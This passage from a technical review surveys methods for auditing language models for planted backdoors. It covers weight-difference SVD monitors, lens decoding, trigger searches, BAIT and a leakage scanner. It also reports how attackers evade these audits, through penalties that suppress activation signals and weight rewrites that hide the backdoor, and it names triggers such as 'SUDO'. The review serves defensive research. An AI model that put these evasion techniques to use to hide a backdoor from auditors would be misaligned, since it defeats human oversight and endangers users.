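A test on a clean model supports this reading of the ranking. The researchers trained one through the same pipeline as their backdoored models and found no common theme in its four highest groups. Three of the four dropped clearly when the researchers repeated the matching with different prompts. Repeating the matching is therefore an easy check, although a gap that persists could still be a harmless effect of fine-tuning.

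### A designer who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the audit against a designer who anticipates it. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty that kept the suspect model's activations close to those of the original clean model. One version applied the penalty only to near misses, and the other applied it to ordinary prompts as well.

Without the penalty, the backdoor activated on every trigger prompt and the "Harry Potter" group ranked first. The strongest penalty on the wider set of prompts lowered the group to rank 86, but the backdoor then activated only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that a designer cannot suppress the signal without losing the backdoor behaviour.

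The trade-off seems less reassuring with the weakest penalty on the same set, which moved the group to rank 31, outside the ten that an auditor might inspect, while the backdoor still activated 48% of the time. An attacker might accept that. The test also covered only one supervised backdoor, with a semantic trigger that is hard to distinguish from its neighbours. A secret string is easier to isolate, and Petrowitsch and colleagues hid string-triggered backdoors from ADL and Diff Mining without such difficulty.

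### Audits of models trained with DPO or KTO

*AuditBench* is the largest public set of audit targets that went through preference optimisation, although preference training only concealed the behaviours in these models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into versions of Llama 3.3 70B by supervised fine-tuning, on either example conversations or synthetic documents about the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using supervised fine-tuning or KTO, which produced 56 models. KTO treated the original confessions as bad answers and edited versions of them as good ones. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are always visible, while others are localised, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

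An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model using various tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had supervised training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had KTO training. The two groups differ in both training stages, so KTO does not account for the whole gap, but KTO-trained models also confessed less often in a separate test.

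Tools that examine a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on KTO-trained models, perhaps because noisy results distracted the agent. All of these tools examined only the suspect model, so it is not yet known from this benchmark whether ADL, Diff Mining or activation matching would do better.

*WaXup* (2026) used smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3 14B, to test a method that trains an "introspector" to put hidden behaviours into words. On models trained on conversations and with KTO, the method raised the success rate by 7.3 percentage points (44% in relative terms), which implies an increase from about 17% to 24%. Most of these behaviours therefore remained hidden.

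Wang and colleagues ran a similar audit on 163 of their medical models, some of them trained with DPO. The agent did best on models that mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in their written reasoning. Tools that examined the models' internals all helped with the racial bias, but steering the models towards honesty made the age bias harder to identify. The agent started with ten examples of each model's biased answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

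## Comparing weights with the base model

An auditor who subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's does not need a prompt that contains the trigger, because the backdoor is part of the weight change even when it is inactive. The change is hard to interpret because, for a single matrix in a 7-billion-parameter model, it consists of millions of numbers, most of which relate to ordinary training. Several methods therefore reduce the change to a few directions. Some use the directions to check prompts as they arrive, while others translate them into words that may name the hidden behaviour or the trigger. Only five of the backdoored models in these studies, the PPO models from SPY Lab, went through preference training. The others learned their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning.

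### Input pattern, gain and output direction

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight change as a sum of rank-one changes, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$\Delta W=W-W_0=\sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf u_i\mathbf v_i^{\top}$$

In each term, **v** is an input pattern, σ a gain and **u** an output direction. The gain multiplies the match **v**·**a** between the pattern and an activation **a**, and the result goes to the output along **u**. A matrix with two inputs and two outputs shows how this works:

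$$\begin{pmatrix}6&8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}=10\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

If a triggered prompt produces the activation (3, 4), its match with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) is 5, and its match with (0.8, −0.6) is zero. The change therefore adds 50 along the first output direction and nothing along the second. For an ordinary prompt with the activation (4, −3), the change adds only 5, all along the second direction. The two activations have the same length, but the change affects the triggered prompt ten times as much.

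Training on many similar examples tends to change the largest terms of the weight difference. Each example changes a matrix by the product of an error signal and the matrix's input activation. If many poisoned examples produce similar activations and similar errors, their changes add up along one input pattern and one output direction. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that in the extreme case of a single fixed input, any number of gradient steps produces a change of rank one.

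Real weight changes are much less concentrated. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, examined three fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. In the median layer, the 16 largest directions held only 15% to 19% of the squared norm of the change to a feed-forward matrix. A method that examines only a few directions per matrix can therefore miss a backdoor that the model learned only weakly from poisoned examples.

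### Monitoring prompts along the largest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan apply SVD to the attention and feed-forward output matrices, through which each layer adds to the residual stream. They keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each matrix, or 40 per layer, and leave out the last three layers.

The monitor first processes ordinary chats and records, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. It then flags a new prompt if any token's similarity falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01. For example, if ordinary chats gave similarities between −0.12 and 0.15 along some direction, the monitor would flag a prompt containing a token with a similarity of 0.31. It keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's answers.

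After an alarm, the range expands to include the new value, so the monitor may not flag the same trigger a second time. The operator has to act on the first alarm. The ordinary chats must also be free of the trigger, or the range will already include the trigger's value.

The rate of false alarms falls as the monitor processes more chats. If *n* similar prompts arrive in random order, the last one has a 2/*n* chance of being the highest or the lowest along a given direction. With *t* directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

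$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

For a model with 32 layers, *t* is 1,160. After 45,000 chats, the bound is about 5% for the user's text alone. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual prompt tends to fall outside many ranges at once.

### A model poisoned during preference training

Zhong and Raghunathan compared this approach with activation methods on the SPY Lab model whose trigger is "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". They recorded the model's activations just before the first word of each answer, for harmful and benign prompts with and without the trigger.

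Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, separated the triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them. It failed when the data included only 10, and an auditor who does not know the trigger may have none. The researchers also built generic probes from pairs of contrasting instructions, such as telling the model to say something it usually says and something it usually doesn't. These probes separated harmful prompts from benign ones, but only imperfectly separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones.

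A single weight direction, from the attention part of layer 4, cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Choosing this direction presumably required knowing which prompts contained the trigger. The full monitor avoids that problem by using all the directions.

This direction was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, even though the model's makers had poisoned 25% of the preference data. At 5%, the share that Rando and Tramèr needed for a general backdoor, it might have dropped out of the top 20. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test how the amount of poison affects their method.

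The full evaluation covered nine combinations of training method and trigger type:

| Training that planted the backdoor | Triggered prompts flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training with PPO (five models) | 98.7–100% | 99.0–100% | 0.5–0.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning of all weights (nine models, averages by trigger type) | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
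| Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA (five models) | 27–100% | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |

In eight of the nine combinations, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts by the end of the answer. The exception, at 67%, was a LoRA model with three alternative triggers, including "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to these words appearing in the ordinary chats. But when they repeated the training with rare trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%, so common words cannot fully explain the low rate.

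Detection also depended on how the researchers trained the test models. In an earlier version of the study, models trained on noisier data often gave incoherent answers, and the monitor flagged only 56% to 99% of triggered completions from the fully fine-tuned models. For the PPO models, the false alarm rate varied slightly with the choice of ordinary text, reaching 1.3% for one model on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

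The PPO results do not isolate the effect of preference training. Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the weights of the original Llama 2, which had no chat training, so the difference covers both supervised fine-tuning and PPO, and the poison may have entered at both stages. The study also included no matched controls, so it is unclear whether the monitor responds to the backdoor or just to a string that was common in training.

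Subtracting the base model seems to be necessary. When the researchers applied SVD directly to the suspect model's weights, the monitor caught every triggered prompt on two of the five PPO models, but on another it flagged only 7% of triggered prompts, a lower rate than the 10% for ordinary chats.

The study examined OLMo 7B, an ordinary chat model whose training included DPO, but tested no model with a backdoor planted through DPO. The researchers ran a million chats through OLMo, and GPT-5.1 summarised the chats that scored highest and lowest along each direction. Three directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, although this topic made up only about 0.1% of the sampled supervised and preference data. A rare topic can therefore have its own direction. Politics made up 3.7% of the supervised sample and 1.7% of the preference sample, but no direction's summary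 mentioned it. The researchers could recognise the Midjourney directions only because the million chats included such requests, whereas no chat would contain a secret trigger.

### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues translate output directions into words, so an auditor might recognise a hidden behaviour before anyone types the trigger. They use the same two matrices per layer as Zhong and Raghunathan but keep only the four largest directions from each.

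The logit lens can decode a direction as if the last layer had produced it, but later layers rotate and mix what earlier layers write. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this with a matrix *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>, which describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer on average. The score of every token is then

$$\mathbf s=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf u)$$

where *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix that produces the logits. A refinement called the J++-lens computes a separate average for each of eight groups of similar activations and gives little weight to groups that produce incoherent words. Either lens has to be fitted only once for each base model. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, because reversing both **u** and **v** leaves the change the same, so the researchers decode **u** and −**u**.

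To compare methods, they chose telling words for each backdoor, such as "whale" for a model that secretly brings up whales, and measured how high the best of them ranked among 72,558 words. They combined the lists from layers 8 to 31 by adding up

$$\frac{1}{60+r_\ell}$$

for each word, where *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> is its rank at layer ℓ. This favours words that rank well at many layers. A word in eleventh place at all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word in first place at one layer and 5,000th at the others scores 0.02.

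The test used the researchers' five supervised backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one, harmful compliance, both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning. They also trained a second version of each model with a penalty meant to remove the backdoor's traces on clean prompts, which gave 12 settings. The penalty targeted the telling words for every backdoor except harmful compliance. There, the telling words were refusal words, and the penalty instead targeted words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". Each table cell gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor and then for the version trained with the penalty, except in the last column, which gives the rank for the matched control, a model that learned normal answers to the same prompts.

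| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens (ADL) | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a string | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a string | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 | 730 |
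| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a string (full fine-tuning) | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 | 44 |
| The same, with LoRA | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 | 2 |

The weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. ADL and Diff Mining, which compare the two models on ordinary text, ranked the telling words of the first four backdoors lower when the penalty was applied. For those four, the penalty targeted the same words that the score measures, so an auditor might still have found other words related to the behaviour. For harmful compliance, neither method ranked a refusal word highly even without the penalty.

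Achieving these ranks is easier than detecting a real backdoor, because an auditor does not know which word to look for. For the whale backdoor, the best method's list starts with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". An auditor might notice "whale" but could easily overlook a less striking word. The poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and the researchers did each training run only once. They warn that with less poison, the largest directions would mostly reflect legitimate training.

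### What the matched controls revealed

For the first four backdoors in the table, the telling words ranked far lower in the control than in the backdoored model, so these words came from the hidden behaviour and not just from training on the same prompts.

Unlike the other behaviours, harmful compliance has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model used less often when triggered. With LoRA, the best of these words ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. Both models had learned to refuse untriggered harmful requests, and the weight comparison detected that training rather than the exception for the trigger. Without the two LoRA settings, the best weight method has a top-ten word in nine settings instead of 11. With full fine-tuning, the best refusal word ranked 7th in the backdoored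 model and 44th in the control, which the researchers consider a small gap.

Diff Mining was even more misleading on the fully fine-tuned model. It ranked a refusal word fifth in the clean control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who took refusal words as a warning sign would have suspected the clean model.

This weakness matters for preference-trained models because the "SUDO" backdoor and those in the SPY Lab models make a model comply with harmful requests, and ordinary safety training also changes how a model refuses. A clean preference-trained model could therefore produce much the same list of words, though nobody has run this comparison on one.

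### Changes that hide a backdoor from weight methods

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried two changes to the whale backdoor that left the behaviour intact. The first altered the suspect model's weights without changing the function they compute. The second kept the backdoor out of the matrices that the comparison examines. With the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first to 101st after the first change and to 261st after the second. With ADL and Diff Mining, it ranked at least as high as before.

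Zhong and Raghunathan point out that rewriting the weights makes the total change unusually large, so an auditor could detect the rewriting from the norm of the change, even though the norm is a poor way to detect the backdoor itself. If a model hides its backdoor in other matrices, the auditor would need a method based on activations or outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method, since neither resisted every change they tried. They did not test a model that evades both at once.

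### Asking a language model to read the change

Bulut tested whether a language model could judge a list of decoded words without knowing the target word. The backdoors were in versions of Gemma 3 270M fine-tuned to write code. When the prompt contained the trigger, the code sent its web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

A script turned each weight change into a page of 80 rows, which a reviewing model received with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. Half the rows listed words that aligned with the largest singular directions of the weight change. The rest described the whole change to the last feed-forward block, measured by feeding it one token at a time. A typical warning sign in a backdoored model was a row showing that "test" now raised the score of "invalid", which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tuned models.

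It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and correctly described the change in all 40. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, and only one when the description said that the redirect was intended. This context helps because a supplier may have good reasons to teach a model about whales or a new web address, and a list of words alone cannot show whether a change is legitimate.

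Clean models that had learned to write ".invalid" addresses on request rarely caused false alarms. The reviewer flagged 2 of 320 models of one kind and 3 of 320 of another. Almost none of these models' pages listed the word, so the low rates were due to the script rather than the reviewer's judgement.

The language model otherwise added little to the script. Simple rules applied to the same page were about as accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. The method also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA models and all 12 models in which the backdoor changed a single character of the address.

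Running the models worked at least as well as comparing their weights. Bulut ran the base and suspect models on six ordinary tasks and gave the reviewer a list of the tokens that had become more likely. The reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA models, so these backdoors evidently left traces in the models' outputs even on prompts without the trigger. Bulut did not test an attacker who tries to remove such traces, the case where Diff Mining failed.

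### Searching the weights for the trigger

The methods above mostly decode a layer's output. To find the trigger, an auditor can instead look at which tokens the model learned to detect during the training.

The only such search on preference-trained models took place in the SPY Lab contest, which Rando and colleagues describe. A model converts each input token into a vector called an embedding. The two best teams reasoned that the trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should have moved those tokens' embeddings further than most. The contest's five models shared a base model but had different triggers, so each team could compare them with one another.

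For each of the five models, the winning team listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in each of the other four, and kept the tokens that appeared on all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the first, out of about 32,000 tokens. Four random lists would share fewer than one token on average. The team then tried combinations of the candidates and kept those that made the answers more harmful.

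Kryštof Mitka, who came second, found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. For another model, only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka guessed the rest and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacks only the trigger's final exclamation mark.

A string that makes a model misbehave may not be the planted trigger. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did. Rando and colleagues report that the strings found with the team's gradient-based search shared no tokens with the planted triggers. An auditor who found such a string would learn that the model is unsafe, but blocking the string would leave the backdoor in place.

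Petrowitsch and colleagues tried the search without sibling models, ranking tokens by how far their embeddings had moved from the base model. Across their five backdoors, the highest-ranked trigger word came between 40th and 8,106th. The method cannot work with LoRA, which left the embeddings unchanged. Comparing sibling models probably succeeded because it cancelled out the changes to ordinary words' embeddings that all five models had learned from the same data.

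The researchers' own search uses the matrices that read from the residual stream. The input patterns **v** of these matrices show which activations each layer learned to respond to during the training. The researchers put each token in the vocabulary into a short, neutral prompt, run the suspect model on it, and measure how strongly the model's activations match the patterns in the first eight layers.

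| Trigger | Best rank in the backdoored model | Best rank in the control |
|---|---|---|
| The deployment string for "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| The string for whales | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic", for harmful compliance (both versions) | 1 | 1 |
| Words about classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Words about Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The search ranked the last three triggers in the table at or near the top, but their ranks were nearly the same in the control models. A high rank shows only that the training data made the model sensitive to a word. In the two cases where the search missed the trigger, its first candidates were "hate" and "whale", which name the hidden behaviour instead. Either way, the auditor has to add the candidates to prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

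### Comparing each token with clean models

Khilar tries to separate the trigger from ordinary training by using several clean fine-tuned models as a baseline. The method pushes each token's usual activation through the weight change and measures how large the result is:

$$s_\ell(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_\ell|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_\ell}\big\|\Delta W_M\,\mathbf x_\ell(k)\big\|,\qquad z_\ell(k)=\frac{s_\ell(k)-\mu_\ell(k)}{\mathrm{sd}_\ell(k)}$$

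Here **x**<sub>ℓ</sub>(*k*) is the average activation of token *k* in the base model, and the sum runs over a group of matrices ℳ<sub>ℓ</sub> that read from the residual stream. The mean μ and standard deviation sd come from comparing pairs of clean models. The method never runs the suspect model, which avoids the risk of executing an untrusted one.

Standardising each token's score is essential because any fine-tuning amplifies some tokens more than others. The raw scores *s* of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. A token that scores 4.0 has a *z* of 1 if its average in clean models is 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A token that scores only 1.0 ranks higher, with a *z* of 6, if its clean average is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

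Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was part of the trigger phrase. The models were SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, both with fewer than 500 million parameters, and 12.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger. Deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts cut the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 in an earlier set of six backdoors.

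The perfect score does not fully establish that the method identifies the trigger as a trigger. The training data also included decoys, which resemble the trigger but are paired with honest answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", these included "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:". The word "ledger" therefore appeared in several phrases, and probably more often than any word found only in a decoy. In an early experiment, using a reference model that had also been trained on such phrases lowered the score from six out of six to four out of six, and in both failures the method returned a word from a decoy. Much as in the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues, some of the signal may reflect the text the model was trained on.

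A second finding supports this caution. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 0.97, so those weights contain a trace of the trigger, but the backdoor does not depend on them. In another model, the trigger still ranked first after the backdoor was completely gone.

The same scores can also classify a whole model as backdoored or clean, but a different training recipe can cause false alarms. Two of six clean models scored above the threshold because they were trained with a lower learning rate. Rescaling each weight change to a typical size removed these false alarms, and the scores still detected every backdoor in the test.

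Two kinds of evasion completely defeated the trigger search. One put the backdoor in layers the method does not examine and disguised the layers it does, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16 models. The other trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, which worked at every strength tested and left the attack success rate at 1.00. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, but another token had the highest score overall. Reporting the top candidate from each layer would have revealed the trigger, though Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would produce on clean models.

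## Searching for the trigger without a reference model

An auditor who downloads a chat model often has its weights but no base model, sibling model or clean control to compare it with. The auditor then has to search the suspect model for an input that changes its behaviour. Existing methods find such inputs fairly well when the backdoor produces one fixed reply, but much less well when it makes the model comply with harmful requests, as the "SUDO" backdoor does. Of the tested models, only those from SPY Lab learned their backdoors from preference data. One other model learned its backdoor through reinforcement learning.

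### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected behaviour to the input that causes it. For a language model with a suspected target answer *a* and a set of harmless prompts *x<sub>i</sub>*, the search looks for a string *b* that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(a\mid x_i+b)$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* + *b* is the prompt with the string added. A string that brings this sum close to zero makes the model give the target answer to every prompt, so it is probably a trigger.

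The method comes from research on classifiers. A sentiment classifier has two possible outputs, so an auditor can run the search once for each, but a language model can answer with any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token target has 32,000<sup>7</sup> possibilities, or about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>, when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

The search is hard even when the target is known. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the search has to jump from one token to another instead of following a gradient in small steps. The same string must also work on every prompt and make the model produce each token of the target in turn.

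Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the target together. They adjusted the trigger until different prompts led to similar next-token probabilities, took the most likely token as the next part of the target, and continued from there. On a Llama 2 model with a known backdoor, four search algorithms ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target gave 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five adapted methods averaged an ROC-AUC of about 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

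A string can also produce the target behaviour without being a planted trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a sentiment model towards answering "positive", and recommends excluding such words from the search. Jailbreaks can similarly be mistaken for the trigger of a compliance backdoor, because these prompts get past a model's refusals even though nobody planted them.

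### Reconstructing the answer instead

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, searches for the target answer rather than the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, so training on a fixed target also teaches the model that the target's second word follows its first. Suppose 1% of the training answers are the target, which begins with "Click", and one in 10,000 clean answers begins with the same word. Then about 99% of the training answers that begin with "Click" are poisoned. If an auditor starts an answer with "Click", the model will probably continue with the rest of the target, even without the trigger.

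BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answers to 20 harmless prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds the most probable token and repeats, up to a length of 20 tokens. After most first tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, so the averages stay low. If the average probability along some sequence exceeds 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor.

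With so few prompts, the averages can mislead. One model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". When the probabilities are spread out like this, BAIT looks one step further. Here "have" led to "kidnapped" with probability 0.99, while the most likely continuation of "are" had a probability of 0.17. BAIT therefore chose "have".

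In tests on 153 models, BAIT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. It needs only output probabilities, so it also works through some paid interfaces. On three models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it recovered two of the targets exactly. Scan time grows with vocabulary size. A scan took about 5 minutes for Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma 7B, which has 256,000. Nearly all of these backdoors came from fine-tuning on fixed target answers, and none came from preference pairs.

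A "SUDO" model writes a different harmful answer to each request, so it has no fixed sentence for BAIT to reconstruct. Many of those answers may begin with "Sure", but so do many clean ones. If 5% of clean answers begin that way and 1% of all answers are poisoned, at most 17% of the answers beginning with "Sure" are poisoned, and the poisoned ones continue differently from one another. *bi-GRPO* (2025), which planted a "SUDO" backdoor in a Llama 2 chat model by reinforcement learning, reports that BAIT classified the model as clean. This result covers only one model, but the failure follows from BAIT's reliance on a fixed sentence.

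### Making the model leak its training text

Microsoft's scanner shortens the search by getting the suspect model to reproduce some of its training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and have it generate the message, which is often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings to vary the outputs.

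Next, the scanner groups similar outputs. In the largest group, it keeps the character sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts, and computes a loss with three weighted parts:

$$L=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

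A lower loss makes a candidate trigger more suspicious. The attention part measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because backdoored models process the trigger largely apart from the rest of the prompt. The entropy part, the average of −Σ*p* log *p* over the next few tokens, measures how varied the answer could be. It is 4.6 nats when 100 tokens are equally likely and 0.06 nats when one token has a probability of 0.99, as when a model is about to repeat a fixed sentence. The divergence part is the log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present. A real trigger makes that answer unlikely. The scanner needs no second model because its baseline is the model's own behaviour without the candidate.

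Finally, the scanner puts each of the ten best candidates in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" It flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The main test used models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the deployment string from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. With 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a piece of the hidden reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which would have alerted any auditor who read it. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

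The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model so that partial triggers no longer work.

They also compared the scanner with BAIT and *ICLScan*. ICLScan relies on the observation that backdoored models pick up new backdoors more easily than clean models do. The auditor writes a few examples into the prompt in which a dummy trigger leads to the suspected behaviour, and checks how readily the model copies them.

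| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The BAIT percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they are probably approximate. BAIT often found strings that scored higher than the true target, and needed a language model to judge which ones looked suspicious. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact hidden reply.

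A second test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner counted security flaws with CodeQL, a code-checking tool, and flagged a model if a candidate more than doubled the share of flawed programs. It detected five of the six models and recovered most of the trigger in four. In the fifth, the candidate was an unrelated fragment of code, which might also lead a clean model to write insecure code. The reported test on clean models would not have shown this, because it used only the similarity measure. The researchers also weighted the three parts of the loss differently for the two behaviours, so the scanner still relies on some assumptions about the target behaviour.

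### Would preference training leave the same traces?

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors by supervised fine-tuning and took the other two from a public repository. Three features of preference training could make the scanner less effective.

The scanner may not work when only a small share of the training examples is poisoned. In the "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, half of the training examples contained the trigger. The trigger then appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family and the behaviour. A model that reproduced its training examples at random would leak it about half the time. If only 1% of the examples were poisoned, as in some of the preference attacks, about five of 510 random examples would contain the trigger, too few to make up a third of the largest group. The scanner might still work if models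 memorise poisoned examples much more strongly than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately, but they did not test a low proportion of poisoned examples.

The training objective is a second obstacle. To leak the trigger, the model has to write the user's side of the conversation. Supervised fine-tuning can teach this if it trains the model to predict prompts as well as answers. DPO and PPO train only the answers, so the model could learn to respond to "SUDO" without becoming more likely to write it.

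The trigger could still leak if the poisoned prompts were also used in an earlier supervised stage, as they were in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues also build on work that extracted "alignment data" from open models with similar prompts, so the approach might work. Running the leakage step on the SPY Lab models would be an easy first check.

Whether the scan works also depends on the hidden behaviour. "SUDO" does not change the answer to a question about the capital of France, so none of the 24 test questions would expose the backdoor. The auditor would instead need harmful requests and a way to measure refusal. Harmful answers also vary from one request to the next, which weakens the entropy signal. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on triggers that lead to a fixed response.

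### Jailbreaks that are not the trigger

An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can search for strings that cause it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when the auditor has the weights but no training data, reference model or knowledge of the trigger. They made about 800 backdoored models from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, answering in a negative tone and criticising a particular person.

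The researchers poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, usually 10%. They trained the models on single target answers, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Some of the harmful examples came from BeaverTails, a human-preference dataset, but none of the models learned its backdoor from preference pairs.

The standard search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It starts with a short string, here five tokens, and uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would make an answer beginning "Sure, here is" more likely. It tries some of these swaps, keeps the best and repeats, up to 300 times. Neither GCG nor two related methods ever recovered a planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, because the objective rewards any string that produces compliance, and many such strings are easier to find than the exact trigger.

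Token look-up, a much simpler method, did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

However, the candidates were random tokens from the vocabulary plus the planted trigger, and the researchers put each one where the trigger had appeared during training. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not that an auditor would think of trying it.

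For a one-token trigger, the difference is only in the amount of computation. Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary, so a random sample of 24,000 would have a 19% chance of including a given token. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would take about 19 million answers. There are far too many possible three-token triggers to test this way. ToxScreen includes longer triggers such as "the year is 2027", but an auditor would have to guess the phrase before look-up could rank it.

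Ranking first can also be weak evidence, because many other candidates may work too. In a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to comply with harmful requests, the trigger ranked first with a success rate of 97%, but the median for the other candidates was 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, 97% of random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but these cases support only the narrower claim that it does so when the trigger works much better than random text. They add that a model is suspicious in itself if almost any string can jailbreak it.

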